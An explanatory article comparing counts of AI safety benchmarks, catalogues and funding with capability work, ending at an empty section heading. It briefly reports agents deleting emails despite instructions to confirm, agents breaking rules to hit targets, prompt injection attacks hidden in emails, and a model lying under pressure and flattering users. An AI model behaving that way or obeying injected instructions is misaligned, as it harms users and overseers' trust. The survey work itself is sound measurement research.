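# Counting AI safety benchmarks and safety research funding against capability work

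## What the counts compare and what they are used to argue

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and researchers put money, staff and computing power into making AI models more capable, for example at writing code, solving mathematics problems or carrying out long tasks unaided. A smaller body of work, AI safety, aims to prevent harm from people who misuse those models or from models that act against their developers' intentions. A large part of this work is testing, in which companies, government institutes, academics and independent firms try to find out what a model can do and how it behaves, ideally before the public gets access.

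Many people think safety work, and safety testing in particular, gets far too little effort. They usually support the claim with a count, but they count very different things, including papers, people and published test scores. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, cited an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Stanford HAI, in *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of an annual statistical report on AI, complained that almost all leading developers publish their scores on capability tests but seldom publish scores on tests of responsible AI, which covers safety, fairness, privacy and more.

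### Benchmarks and evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare AI models. An evaluation is the whole process of measuring a model. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, made this distinction in an early 2025 request for proposals, which said that an evaluation includes the test conditions, the benchmark or other tasks, the grading and the reporting of results. One benchmark can therefore be used in many evaluations, and a model may score differently in two of them because one team gave it better tools or more attempts.

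*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses the terms differently. In it, "evaluation" means the set of tasks itself, which a footnote says others call a benchmark. The labels on two counts are therefore not enough to tell whether they cover the same objects.

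A capability benchmark measures how well a model performs tasks. A standard example is SWE-bench, which Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) describes as a set of 2,294 software engineering problems drawn from real issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. A model scores higher when it solves more of them.

A safety benchmark is one presented as measuring harm, risk or resistance to misuse, either by its authors or by someone compiling a catalogue. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), the typical design is a list of requests for unsafe information or illegal advice, plus a method for judging each answer safe or unsafe. SORRY-Bench follows this design and includes an automatic judge that gives each response a yes-or-no verdict.

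A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would be harmful if someone misused the model or lost control of it. The usual example is hacking, and Cybench supplies tasks for testing it: multi-step computer security exercises, the hardest of which take people days. British and American government institutes ran Cybench on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations from "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm.

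Cybench, a hacking test, is similar to SWE-bench in that both reward a model for completing difficult technical work, but people interpret the scores differently. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. They note that GPT-5 knows more and writes more coherently than the much older GPT-2, but may do worse on safety because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Whoever does the counting therefore has to choose whether to class a hacking test as safety work or capability work, and researchers disagree about that choice.

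### Benchmarks, papers, money and people

A count of benchmarks gives each one the same weight, however much work or money went into it. Someone who collects a few hundred harmful questions and has another model grade the answers adds one to the total. By contrast, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reports that a single suite of high-quality safety evaluations can take a small research team months. Open Philanthropy expected to pay between $0.2 million and $5 million per project.

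Some tests also require buying expensive information. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular security benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to buy information about those flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty flaws for this single benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone tested a model.

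Much safety testing never becomes a benchmark. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who have an AI model's help with people who have, say, only an internet search. In safeguard testing, experts attack a model's protections by hand. Companies also run private tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* includes some of this testing because it counts evaluations cited in system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. It covers 519 evaluations from 75 system cards, and 68 percent of the evaluations were internal. A catalogue of public benchmarks would leave out any of those internal tests that companies kept private.

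Paper counts have a similar weakness, because a short workshop note and the result of a three-year project each count once, and unpublished company research does not count. Funding totals reflect differences in scale better, but they combine wages with computing, which can cost more than wages in AI research. Headcounts are easy to picture, but they count a researcher with ten chips the same as one with ten thousand.

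An organisation's apparent size can depend heavily on the unit of counting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the British government's AI Security Institute over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, but a list of organisations counts it as one entry. The budget works out at no more than about £660,000 per technical employee, presumably so high because it also pays for computing, other staff and outside work.

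### Totals, flows, shares and growth

Even when the unit is settled, the same records can support quite different headlines. Suppose a country spends $10 million on AI safety and $1,000 million on AI capability in one year. Each year after that, safety spending doubles and capability spending grows by 50%.

| | Safety ($m) | Capability ($m) | Safety share | Capability-to-safety ratio | Gap ($m) |
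|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 100 to 1 | 990 |
| Year 2 | 20 | 1,500 | 1.3% | 75 to 1 | 1,480 |
| Year 3 | 40 | 2,250 | 1.7% | 56 to 1 | 2,210 |
| Total to date | 70 | 4,750 | 1.5% | 68 to 1 | 4,680 |

Safety spending is growing twice as fast as capability spending in percentage terms, yet the gap between them has more than doubled. Both statements are correct because safety spending started from a much smaller amount. At these rates, the gap would keep widening for fourteen years, and safety spending would take about sixteen years to catch up.

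Each yearly row shows the money spent in that year, and the last row shows the total to date. The total is slower to reflect recent changes, so safety has 1.5 percent of all the money spent so far but 1.7 percent of the latest year's. Catalogues of benchmarks are also totals, and they keep benchmarks that have become saturated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "saturated" to mean that many models score near the top and the test no longer separates them well. So the number of benchmarks ever made can rise while the number still useful for testing the newest models falls.

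Funding figures are also easy to misread, because funders and companies often announce commitments that cover several years. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to that date, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The percentage applies to the 2023 total, so if the company's computing power later doubled, the pledge would amount to 10 percent of it.

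The safety share is the number of safety items divided by the number of all AI items in the same collection. The capability-to-safety ratio is the money or staff assigned to capability divided by the money or staff assigned to safety. In the invented country, either measure can be calculated from the other because every dollar goes to capability or safety. Real companies also use resources to serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety's share is 5 percent of all computing and about 9 percent of research computing, and the capability-to-safety ratio is 10 to 1. All three figures are correct, so a critic and a defender of the company could each cite a different one accurately.

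Bengio and colleagues called on companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. If all the rest went to capability, a one-third share would mean a 2 to 1 ratio of capability to safety spending. Research budgets leave out the cost of serving customers, so the target should be compared with the 9 percent in Gan's example, not the 5 percent.

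A constant share can also hide a lot of growth. Computing power in Gan's scenario doubles every six months, so a safety team that keeps its 5 percent has twice as much computing power six months later, even though its position relative to capability research hasn't changed.

### The underinvestment argument

People who use these counts to call for more safety testing seldom write out the steps. Put in order, the usual argument runs:

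1. The count of safety work is low.
2. The count tracks the effort that goes into safety.
3. That effort is below the level that would be worthwhile.
4. So safety evaluation is underfunded.

Catalogues, publication databases, grant records and budgets provide evidence on whether the count is low, but the answer depends on what it is compared with. Bengio and colleagues compare safety work with capability work. Apollo Research compares existing tests with those the field needs, and reports a consensus among the developers, academics and government testers it spoke to that every area of risk has far fewer tests than it should. It describes this as its own reading of conversations rather than the result of structured interviews. Checking such a claim would require listing the ways a model could cause harm in one area and seeing how many of them existing tests cover, because a comparison with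 the number of capability benchmarks would not settle it. Both comparisons also depend on a study's inclusion rule, which determines what counts as safety work.

Evidence on whether the count tracks effort includes what tests cost to build, how many hours people spend on them, and how much work goes unseen. Apollo Research estimates that running evaluations accounts for perhaps 10 percent of the total effort and cost in many cases, so records of tests run would be a poor guide to the work of designing them. Some research is also hard to assign to one side because it serves both purposes; Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability. Effort is also an imperfect measure of safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reports that about 2 percent of papers at top machine learning venues are safety-relevant, but cautions that the proportion of researchers working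 on safety does not determine how safe AI is, since the problem is social as well as technical.

No count, however careful, can show that effort is below what would be worthwhile. That takes an estimate of what more effort would achieve and what it would displace. Bengio and colleagues offer a qualitative case: many safety problems will probably not solve themselves as models improve, few people have worked on them, and so more research may make progress. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to put a number on it. Jones, an economist at Stanford, treats the chance that AI causes human extinction like any other risk of death and asks what share of national income, *s*, people should give up to reduce it, even if they care nothing for future generations. The condition for the best level of spending is

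*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life.

For a rough estimate, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent and that 1 percent more spending cuts it by 0.01 percent of its size. Jones also assumes that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 times a year's consumption, based on the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, or roughly 1.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year.

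The full model, with its baseline assumptions, gives 15.8 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the average was slightly over 8 percent. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the right amount was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked. Jones believes the right sum is far above present spending. But he assumes, rather than measures, how well the money works, and the simulations cover a wide range of values for it.

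Other possible uses of the money also matter. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an online post about Jones's paper ("ooms" are factors of ten), objected that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculations. On this view, spending can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of a donor's next dollar. Companies face different alternatives. In Gan's model, a company takes extra computing for safety either from customers, who lose services, or from capability research, which slows down.

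Jones's figure covers anything that lowers the risk, so someone who accepted it would still need a reason to spend the money on tests in particular. One possible reason is that the market will not pay for them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that tests for the most advanced models should be treated as a public good and that governments should fund them as they fund measurement standards. Apollo Research observes that companies have little incentive to buy or build evaluations while most testing is voluntary. Testing is also limited by access to models. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single usage-capped connection shared with other testers. A larger budget could pay for better tests, but it would not by itself make developers provide their models earlier.

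## Catalogues of safety benchmarks and of capability benchmarks

Three catalogues of safety benchmarks came out in the first half of 2026, with 195, 210 and 40 entries. Their compilers used different rules for what to include, and none set out to cover capability benchmarks as well, so the totals alone can't show whether safety testing lags behind capability testing.

### How the three safety catalogues were made

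*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), published in April, catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. It is a workbook of linked sheets. One sheet lists each benchmark's release date, languages, number of test items, licence and other details. Another describes how each metric, or type of score, is calculated. Solanke used a standard extraction prompt and fixed vocabularies to keep the entries consistent, but the paper gives no search terms or inclusion rule. The selection was evidently broad, since it includes SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions) and a test of financial intelligence.

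Yu and colleagues, whose review appeared in January, are much more open about their method. They searched the proceedings of six conferences and libraries, along with preprints (papers posted online before peer review), for titles or abstracts containing "benchmark" and at least one of a dozen or so terms such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial". They then read the abstracts and kept papers in English that introduced a safety-related benchmark. Their inclusion rule covers any effort to prevent or reduce immediate or long-term harm from AI, so their list extends well beyond chatbots, to bias in face recognition, self-driving software on unfamiliar roads and security flaws in Android apps.

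The figure of 210 is a sample size, so it doesn't measure how many safety benchmarks exist. Yu and colleagues read benchmarks in batches to study how people design them. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns, and the team continued to 210 to make sure.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, published in May, looked only at tests of agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or running code. They searched four databases of papers between January and March 2026, combining words for agents, for danger and for testing. They also followed citations from three well-known papers and went through the proceedings of five conferences. To get in, a benchmark had to meet three conditions:

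- it tests agents that can use tools, run code or act on their surroundings;
- it explicitly measures safety, security or alignment, and not only success at a task;
- it comes with enough data, code or detail for other people to repeat the test.

Forty benchmarks met Li and colleagues' criteria. They kept five related items separate, including a training dataset and two defence systems that include small tests. They excluded chatbot tests such as ToxiGen, which concerns toxic text, and capability tests such as SWE-bench. Their catalogue has the most clearly defined scope of the three, but it covers only one part of the field.

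### How much the catalogues overlap

Only three of the 40 agent benchmarks are also among the 210: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and MACHIAVELLI. The other two catalogues overlap more. Seven of eleven pre-2026 benchmarks that Solanke uses as examples are also on Yu and colleagues' list. If that proportion held throughout, the two catalogues would share roughly 115 benchmarks. The real overlap could be much smaller or larger, because the sample is small and Solanke chose the examples to illustrate confusing metrics.

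Together the three catalogues contain at least 260 different benchmarks. The review contributes 209, one fewer than its number of entries, because it lists a bias test called UNQOVER twice. The agent survey adds 37, and at least 14 of Solanke's examples are in neither of the others.

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing some fish, then checking what fraction of a second catch has marks. In principle, the same method could estimate the size of the whole field from the overlap. If the 209 benchmarks include 7 of Solanke's 11 examples, they make up about 64 percent of the field, which would contain about 330 benchmarks. But the same 209 include only 3 of the 34 agent benchmarks released before 2026, or 9 percent, which implies a field of nearly 2,400.

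The method works only if all benchmarks had the same chance of being found, and they plainly did not here. The conference search found many tests of bias, toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) but few tests of agents. Neither estimate is usable as a total, but the gap between them suggests that a catalogue can cover one area of safety fairly thoroughly and miss most of another.

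### Safety's share of a mixed collection

Calculating the share of benchmarks that test safety requires a collection that gathers safety and capability benchmarks under the same rule. One candidate is *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (August 2025), in which Ni, Chen and colleagues describe 283 benchmarks they consider representative. They sort these into tests of general abilities such as reasoning, tests in particular domains such as law or physics, and tests with a specific target. The last group includes a section on risk and reliability, with subsections on safety, hallucination, robustness and data leaks. The section on agents also has a safety subsection.

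To get the safety share, one would count the benchmarks in the two safety subsections and divide by 283, so that each benchmark adds about a third of a percentage point. The space that the survey gives to each subject offers a rough idea of the result:

1. The chapters that describe benchmarks run from page 6 to page 34, or about 28 pages.
2. The two safety subsections take up about one page each, so about 2 pages in all.
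3. Dividing 2 by 28 gives a safety share of about 7 percent.

If benchmarks were spread evenly over the pages, 7 percent would be about 20 of the 283. A broader rule that also counted hallucination, robustness and data leaks would include the whole risk and reliability section and raise the total to about 5 pages, which is 18 percent, or about 50 benchmarks. These are shares of pages, and one page of tables can cover many benchmarks, so they should not be quoted as counts. The numerator and denominator do come from the same source, but Ni and colleagues chose which benchmarks were representative, so the result partly reflects their judgement of what mattered.

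A second collection comes from *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which an Oxford-led team reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from conferences to find out whether they measure what they are supposed to measure. One advantage of a conference collection is that every entry passed through a similar filter, but it would miss a lot of recent safety work. Only 17 of the 40 agent benchmarks had been peer reviewed when Li and colleagues compiled their list, so a rule that admitted only reviewed papers would have excluded more than half of them. Whether such a rule would understate or overstate safety's share of benchmarks depends on what proportion of capability benchmarks it would also exclude.

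Dividing one catalogue's total by another's does not give a share, because a share requires every item in the numerator to be in the denominator too. None of the ratios 210/283 (74 percent), 195/445 (44 percent) and 40/283 (14 percent) meets this requirement. The 210, for example, include tests of face recognition and self-driving cars, which do not belong in a survey of language model benchmarks.

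These ratios also depend on how long the compilers kept collecting. If Yu and colleagues had stopped at 160 benchmarks, when they first stopped finding new patterns, the 74 percent would have been 57 percent. Adding the totals before dividing doesn't help either, because some benchmarks may be in both collections and would be counted twice.

### Did the making of safety benchmarks peak in 2023?

Solanke reports that releases of safety benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023, up 307 percent from the year before. Solanke connects this increase with the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the attention that followed. Releases fell by 18 percent in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Solanke suggests that researchers are beginning to move from making new benchmarks to refining existing ones.

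If that is right, it matters for the argument about neglect, because capability was advancing quickly in the same years. The dates in the other two catalogues can be used to check this. In the table below, the 2024 and 2025 figures for Solanke are calculated from the reported percentages, and the 2026 figure is the number of Solanke's examples dated 2026. The figures for the 210-benchmark review use the year given in its citation of each benchmark.

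| Benchmarks by year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solanke | 57 | about 47 | 38 or fewer | at least 10 |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 | 77 | 39 | none |
| Li and colleagues (agents only) | 2 | 11 | 21 | 6 |

The number of agent benchmarks clearly did not decline. It nearly doubled in 2025, and the six from early 2026 cover less than three months. This alone doesn't prove that the total number of benchmarks kept rising. If Solanke had found every agent benchmark on the other list, at most 17 of the benchmarks from 2025 would be about something else, compared with about 36 in 2024. Researchers may well have lost interest in chatbot tests and moved to agents, in which case the total could really have fallen.

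Late cataloguing probably explains much of the 2025 fall, however. Solanke's project had assessed 176 benchmarks by November 2025, and the catalogue later grew to 195. At least ten entries are from 2026, so unless Solanke also removed some, no more than nine were added from all earlier years. Benchmarks released at the end of 2025 had little chance of being included, and there were many of them. Six of the 21 agent benchmarks from that year appeared as preprints in November or December. Solanke's entries for early 2026 are also evidence against a slowdown. Ten in under three months is a rate of more than 40 a year, higher than the total for 2025.

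The review's count peaks in 2024 instead of 2023, partly because of how benchmarks are dated. A benchmark often appears first as a preprint and then at a conference the following year. Solanke dates RuLES and HEx-PHI to 2023 and OR-Bench to 2024, while Yu and colleagues cite each of them a year later. Shifting a few dozen benchmarks by a year would be enough to move the peak. Yu and colleagues also did not intend their sample to measure trends, so the fall in their count in 2025 is weak evidence of a decline.

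The smaller fall in 2024 is harder to dismiss, since Solanke had more than a year to find benchmarks from that year. But it is a difference of about ten benchmarks in a catalogue with no stated search method. This evidence suggests that safety benchmark development grew very fast in 2023 and then shifted towards agents. It is still unclear whether the total has declined since 2023.

### Too many benchmarks, or too few?

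Solanke argues that researchers already have plenty of safety benchmarks and that the main problem is fragmentation, since the benchmarks don't fit together and their makers don't maintain them. If so, a campaign for more benchmarks would not address the main problem. Solanke cites several figures as evidence, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

Only 7 of the 195 benchmarks are in the catalogue's "Popular" tier, which is for benchmarks that have become a community standard or are highly cited. This is consistent with a fragmented field in which most teams build their own tests and few adopt anyone else's. Popularity also does not guarantee quality. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations but never went through peer review.

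Solanke classes 137 of the 195 benchmarks, or 70 percent, as having a stale GitHub repository, and 96 as having a stale dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A fixed list of questions can keep working without edits, so it would be too harsh to count only the 58 benchmarks without stale repositories. But such a list does lose value over time, because the questions may end up in the data used to train new models, and because models may become too capable for the questions to test them well.

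Solanke gives no threshold for "stale", and the number may reflect little more than age. At most 38 of the benchmarks are from 2025 and at most 19 are from 2026, even if everything added after November 2025 is counted as 2026. That leaves at least 138 from 2024 or earlier, almost exactly the number of stale repositories. Calling every repository stale after about a year would produce much the same result, even in a field that maintained its repositories normally.

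The figure for languages is better evidence of scarcity than of fragmentation. Of the 195 benchmarks, 165 are only in English, and many of the other 30 cover Chinese. Someone who wants to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Thai has very few benchmarks to choose from, even though there are many in English.

### Scores that don't agree

The strongest support for the fragmentation claim is Solanke's comparison of metrics. Three benchmarks, for example, report a "safety score", but one measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, another how well it adapts its answers to a particular student, and the third how it handles medical requests. "Refusal rate" is even less consistent. A high rate is good on a benchmark of harmful requests but bad on OR-Bench, which counts refusals of harmless ones. Solanke did not count how often such conflicts occur across the catalogue,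 and says a count would strengthen the case.

Li and colleagues went a step further and tested whether benchmarks agree in practice. They collected results for twelve models on four agent benchmarks:

- AgentHarm, in which a user asks the agent to do something harmful;
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email;
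- ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules in order to meet a performance target.

They then ranked the models from safest to least safe on each benchmark and compared the rankings with Kendall's *W*, a statistic that is 1 when all the rankings are the same and 0 when they don't agree at all. *W* was 0.10, which they could not distinguish from chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench, but the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against it every time.

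Some of this disagreement is no cause for concern, because the four benchmarks cover three different risks. An agent that refuses to help a criminal may still be easy to trick with a hidden instruction. The disagreement between the two benchmarks meant to test the same risk is more worrying. Every attack in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4, but none of the 50 in InjecAgent did, so a developer could truthfully report either extreme. InjecAgent also hardly separated the models, because ten of the eleven with complete results scored zero on it.

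Two tests of prompt injection that give opposite results are not simply duplicates, so it may be right to count both as benchmarks. But neither test alone establishes how well a model resists the attack, and a longer list of benchmarks doesn't mean that researchers are closer to knowing.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A large catalogue may also contain many tests of the same kind. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks using a risk-management grid that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

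| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of it and understand it | Toxic text, known jailbreaks | 170 |
| Aware of it but don't fully understand it | New jailbreaks found by automated search | 33 |
| Understood in other fields but overlooked in safety testing | Driving software in unfamiliar conditions | 5 |
| Neither aware of it nor understand it | Unexpected behaviour when several agents interact | 2 |

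81 percent of the benchmarks test risks that their makers defined in advance. The format of the tests is also narrow. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use a fixed dataset and 143 use a single question and answer, although people usually have longer exchanges with chatbots. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm, so on the others a model that gives slightly rude advice could fail in the same way as one that helps with a weapon.

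These numbers are inexact, and Yu and colleagues call them indicative trends. They listed one benchmark, UNQOVER, twice, which provides a small test of their coding. Both entries went into the same row of the grid but received different marks in three of the nine columns that the coders filled in, including the one for whether the main metric is a simple pass or fail. A single case proves little, but it is a reason not to rely on differences of a few percentage points. The group of 170 is so much larger than the others that it would still be the largest despite errors of this size.

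It is less clear that 170 is too many. Car makers' crash tests cover only known kinds of collision, and this isn't usually seen as a fault. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, which is difficult to write for a failure nobody has imagined. Researchers are more likely to discover new failures by exploring a model freely or studying how people use it, and catalogues of benchmarks leave out most of that work. The 2 in the bottom row may therefore understate how much effort goes into looking for surprises. Still, the figure shows that another hundred benchmarks of the usual kind would do little to reveal new dangers.

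Li and colleagues found gaps that are easier to fill because people already know about the risks. They recorded which of ten categories of risk each agent benchmark was mainly designed to test. Nine were designed for risks that arise when several agents interact, and seven for attacks on an agent's memory or similar problems. None was designed mainly for robustness, though seven touch on it. Robustness includes whether an agent behaves just as safely when a user rewords a request, and whether a small early mistake grows over a long task.

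Even the well-covered categories have gaps. An agent working on a long task has to condense its notes periodically, and may drop an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" when it does. Li and colleagues cite a case from February 2026 in which an agent deleted emails after being told to confirm first. They found no benchmark that tests for this failure, which can happen without an attacker. Nearly all of the seven memory benchmarks cover deliberate attacks.

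Realistic tests are also scarce. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified sandboxes, four run real tools inside an isolated computer environment, one uses a language model to imitate the tools, and one uses live websites. Only six examine dangerous tendencies in the agent itself, such as resistance to being shut down. All six are from 2025 or 2026, so counts from a couple of years ago would be badly outdated on this point.

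The catalogues show fragmentation in some areas and scarcity in others. There are many English-language tests of toxicity, bias and jailbreaks, which are hard to compare, but few tests of robustness or realistic agent behaviour, and few in most other languages. Li and colleagues recommend that the field agree on a common set of 8 to 10 benchmarks and that somebody build the missing robustness tests. These findings are compatible with the shortage of tests that Apollo Research reported, since a catalogue of 195 benchmarks may contain very few that meet a particular need.

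### Are capability benchmarks any better kept?

The upkeep figures would be evidence of neglect only if capability benchmarks were better maintained. Solanke examined only safety benchmarks, so the study offers no comparison for the 70 percent with stale repositories. Academic researchers in general may tend to abandon datasets once the paper is published.

Reviewers who cover benchmarks of all kinds have mostly asked other questions. Bean and colleagues asked whether tests measure what they are supposed to. Ni and colleagues criticise benchmarks for scores inflated by leaked test questions, for cultural and linguistic bias, and for not examining how a model reaches its answers. For 14 well-known tests of language ability, they record the data source, size, scoring method and number of citations, but not the date of the last update, so their review has no equivalent of Solanke's count of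 stale repositories.

The same 14 benchmarks do allow a rough comparison on two other points, the first of which is adoption. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, has 8,607 citations, while BiGGenBench has 7. The three most cited of the 14 account for about 61 percent of all their citations. It is evidently normal for capability benchmarks too that a few are famous and many are neglected, so Solanke's 7 popular benchmarks out of 195 don't show that safety is unusual.

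Second, seven of the 14 cover more than one language, compared with a small minority of the safety benchmarks. This comparison overstates how multilingual capability testing is, because one would expect tests of language ability to cover the most languages, and Ni and colleagues complain of persistent inequality between languages even in those tests. A fair comparison would take coding, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks from the same years as the safety benchmarks, apply one definition of "stale" to both groups, and compare benchmarks of the same age.

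Capability benchmarks also become saturated, however well their makers maintain them. Google's language model BERT quickly dominated GLUE, later models passed the human score, and researchers responded with a harder set, SuperGLUE. A catalogue that includes GLUE and SuperGLUE counts them as two benchmarks, though a developer testing a new model would have use for neither. Capability totals therefore need the same downward adjustment for age as safety totals, but the size of that adjustment is unknown for both.

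## Which benchmarks AI developers report

A catalogue counts each safety benchmark once, however many developers use it, so the number of benchmarks can grow without companies running more tests before a release. Counting the results that developers publish is a better measure of use, though it misses any tests that companies run but don't report.

Developers publish most of these results in system cards (some companies call them model cards) and on the web pages that announce a new model.

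### The AI Index tables

The most prominent count of the benchmarks developers report is in two tables in the responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven well-known models, each from a different company, had reported results on each of nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible AI benchmarks.

The capability list includes MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified. The responsible AI list is BBQ, HarmBench, Cybench, SimpleQA, Toxic WildChat, StrongREJECT, WMDP, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. These cover different subjects. BBQ measures social bias, StrongREJECT tests resistance to jailbreaks, and WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer.

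| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

On this count, developers were about seven times as likely to report a given capability benchmark as a given responsible AI benchmark. Stanford HAI notes that only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks, and that the 2024 and 2025 editions found a similar gap. The seven companies reported five results across the nine responsible AI benchmarks, so at least four of the benchmarks had no results from any of these companies, though a catalogue would still count all nine.

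The capability table is slightly easier to fill because any of three versions of MMLU counts for a tick, and so does either of two versions of GPQA. But this can't explain much of the gap. Six models have at least one capability tick, so the MMLU and GPQA rows contain at most 12 of the 36 ticks. Outside those rows, developers filled at least 24 of 49 cells, or 49 percent.

A bigger problem is that the responsible AI list is old. Stanford HAI gives dates for seven of the nine benchmarks on it, and none is later than 2024. The capability list includes two from 2025, AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. A company that had switched to newer safety benchmarks would get no credit for them.

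### What an empty cell means

Grok 4.1 has no ticks in either table, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives scores on three of the nine responsible AI benchmarks: WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay (in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword). xAI published the card alongside the model, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, so it was available months before the Index came out.

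Adding those three raises the total from 5 to 8 of 63, or 13 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer the only model with more than two ticks. Developers still reported capability benchmarks about four and a half times as often. But the responsible AI table has so few ticks that counting one overlooked six-page document increases the total by more than half.

xAI also reported nine public tests that aren't on the Index's list. They include AgentHarm and AgentDojo, as well as MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. The card has none of the Index's nine capability benchmarks, so in this document the imbalance runs the other way. Some of the results were unflattering. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering lied on 49 percent of the MASK questions, compared with 43 percent for Grok 4, and its rate of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's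 wrong suggestion) rose from 7 to 19 percent.

A tick doesn't mean the score is comparable either. GPT-5.2 is the only model with a tick for StrongREJECT, but OpenAI used an adapted version of the test. OpenAI removed the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because the full set was saturated. It also graded the answers against its own policies. If another company reported a score on the original StrongREJECT, the two scores wouldn't show which model was harder to jailbreak.

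Gemini 3 has an empty responsible AI column, but Google did publish safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports most content-safety results as changes relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro on private tests. For example, it lists a change of 10.4 percent on the company's main test of text safety without giving either model's score. A reader can't tell how often the new model produces harmful text, or compare it with another company's model. Google DeepMind was more specific about dangerous capabilities, reporting that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of hacking tests and none of 13 in a newer set.

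For DeepSeek, the empty column probably reflects a real lack of reporting. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a looser rule than the Index and includes any dangerous-capability evaluation that a company reported, whether or not it used a well-known benchmark. For biology and chemistry, the table lists more than ten evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek R1, which is an earlier model than the DeepSeek model in the Index.

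Stanford HAI warns that its table isn't evidence that companies ignore responsible AI, because they also run internal evaluations, alignment tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It criticizes companies for seldom disclosing this work through a common set of benchmarks that outsiders can compare. The evidence supports that criticism, but it doesn't show that they do seven times as much capability testing as safety testing.

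xAI's card includes an example of what can go wrong with private tests. The company disclosed that an error in its settings had affected the refusal scores in previous cards. The test contained prompts in six languages, but only the English ones had been evaluated. Outsiders would have had trouble finding this mistake, because the prompts are not public.

### Pages and named tests in the 2026 system cards

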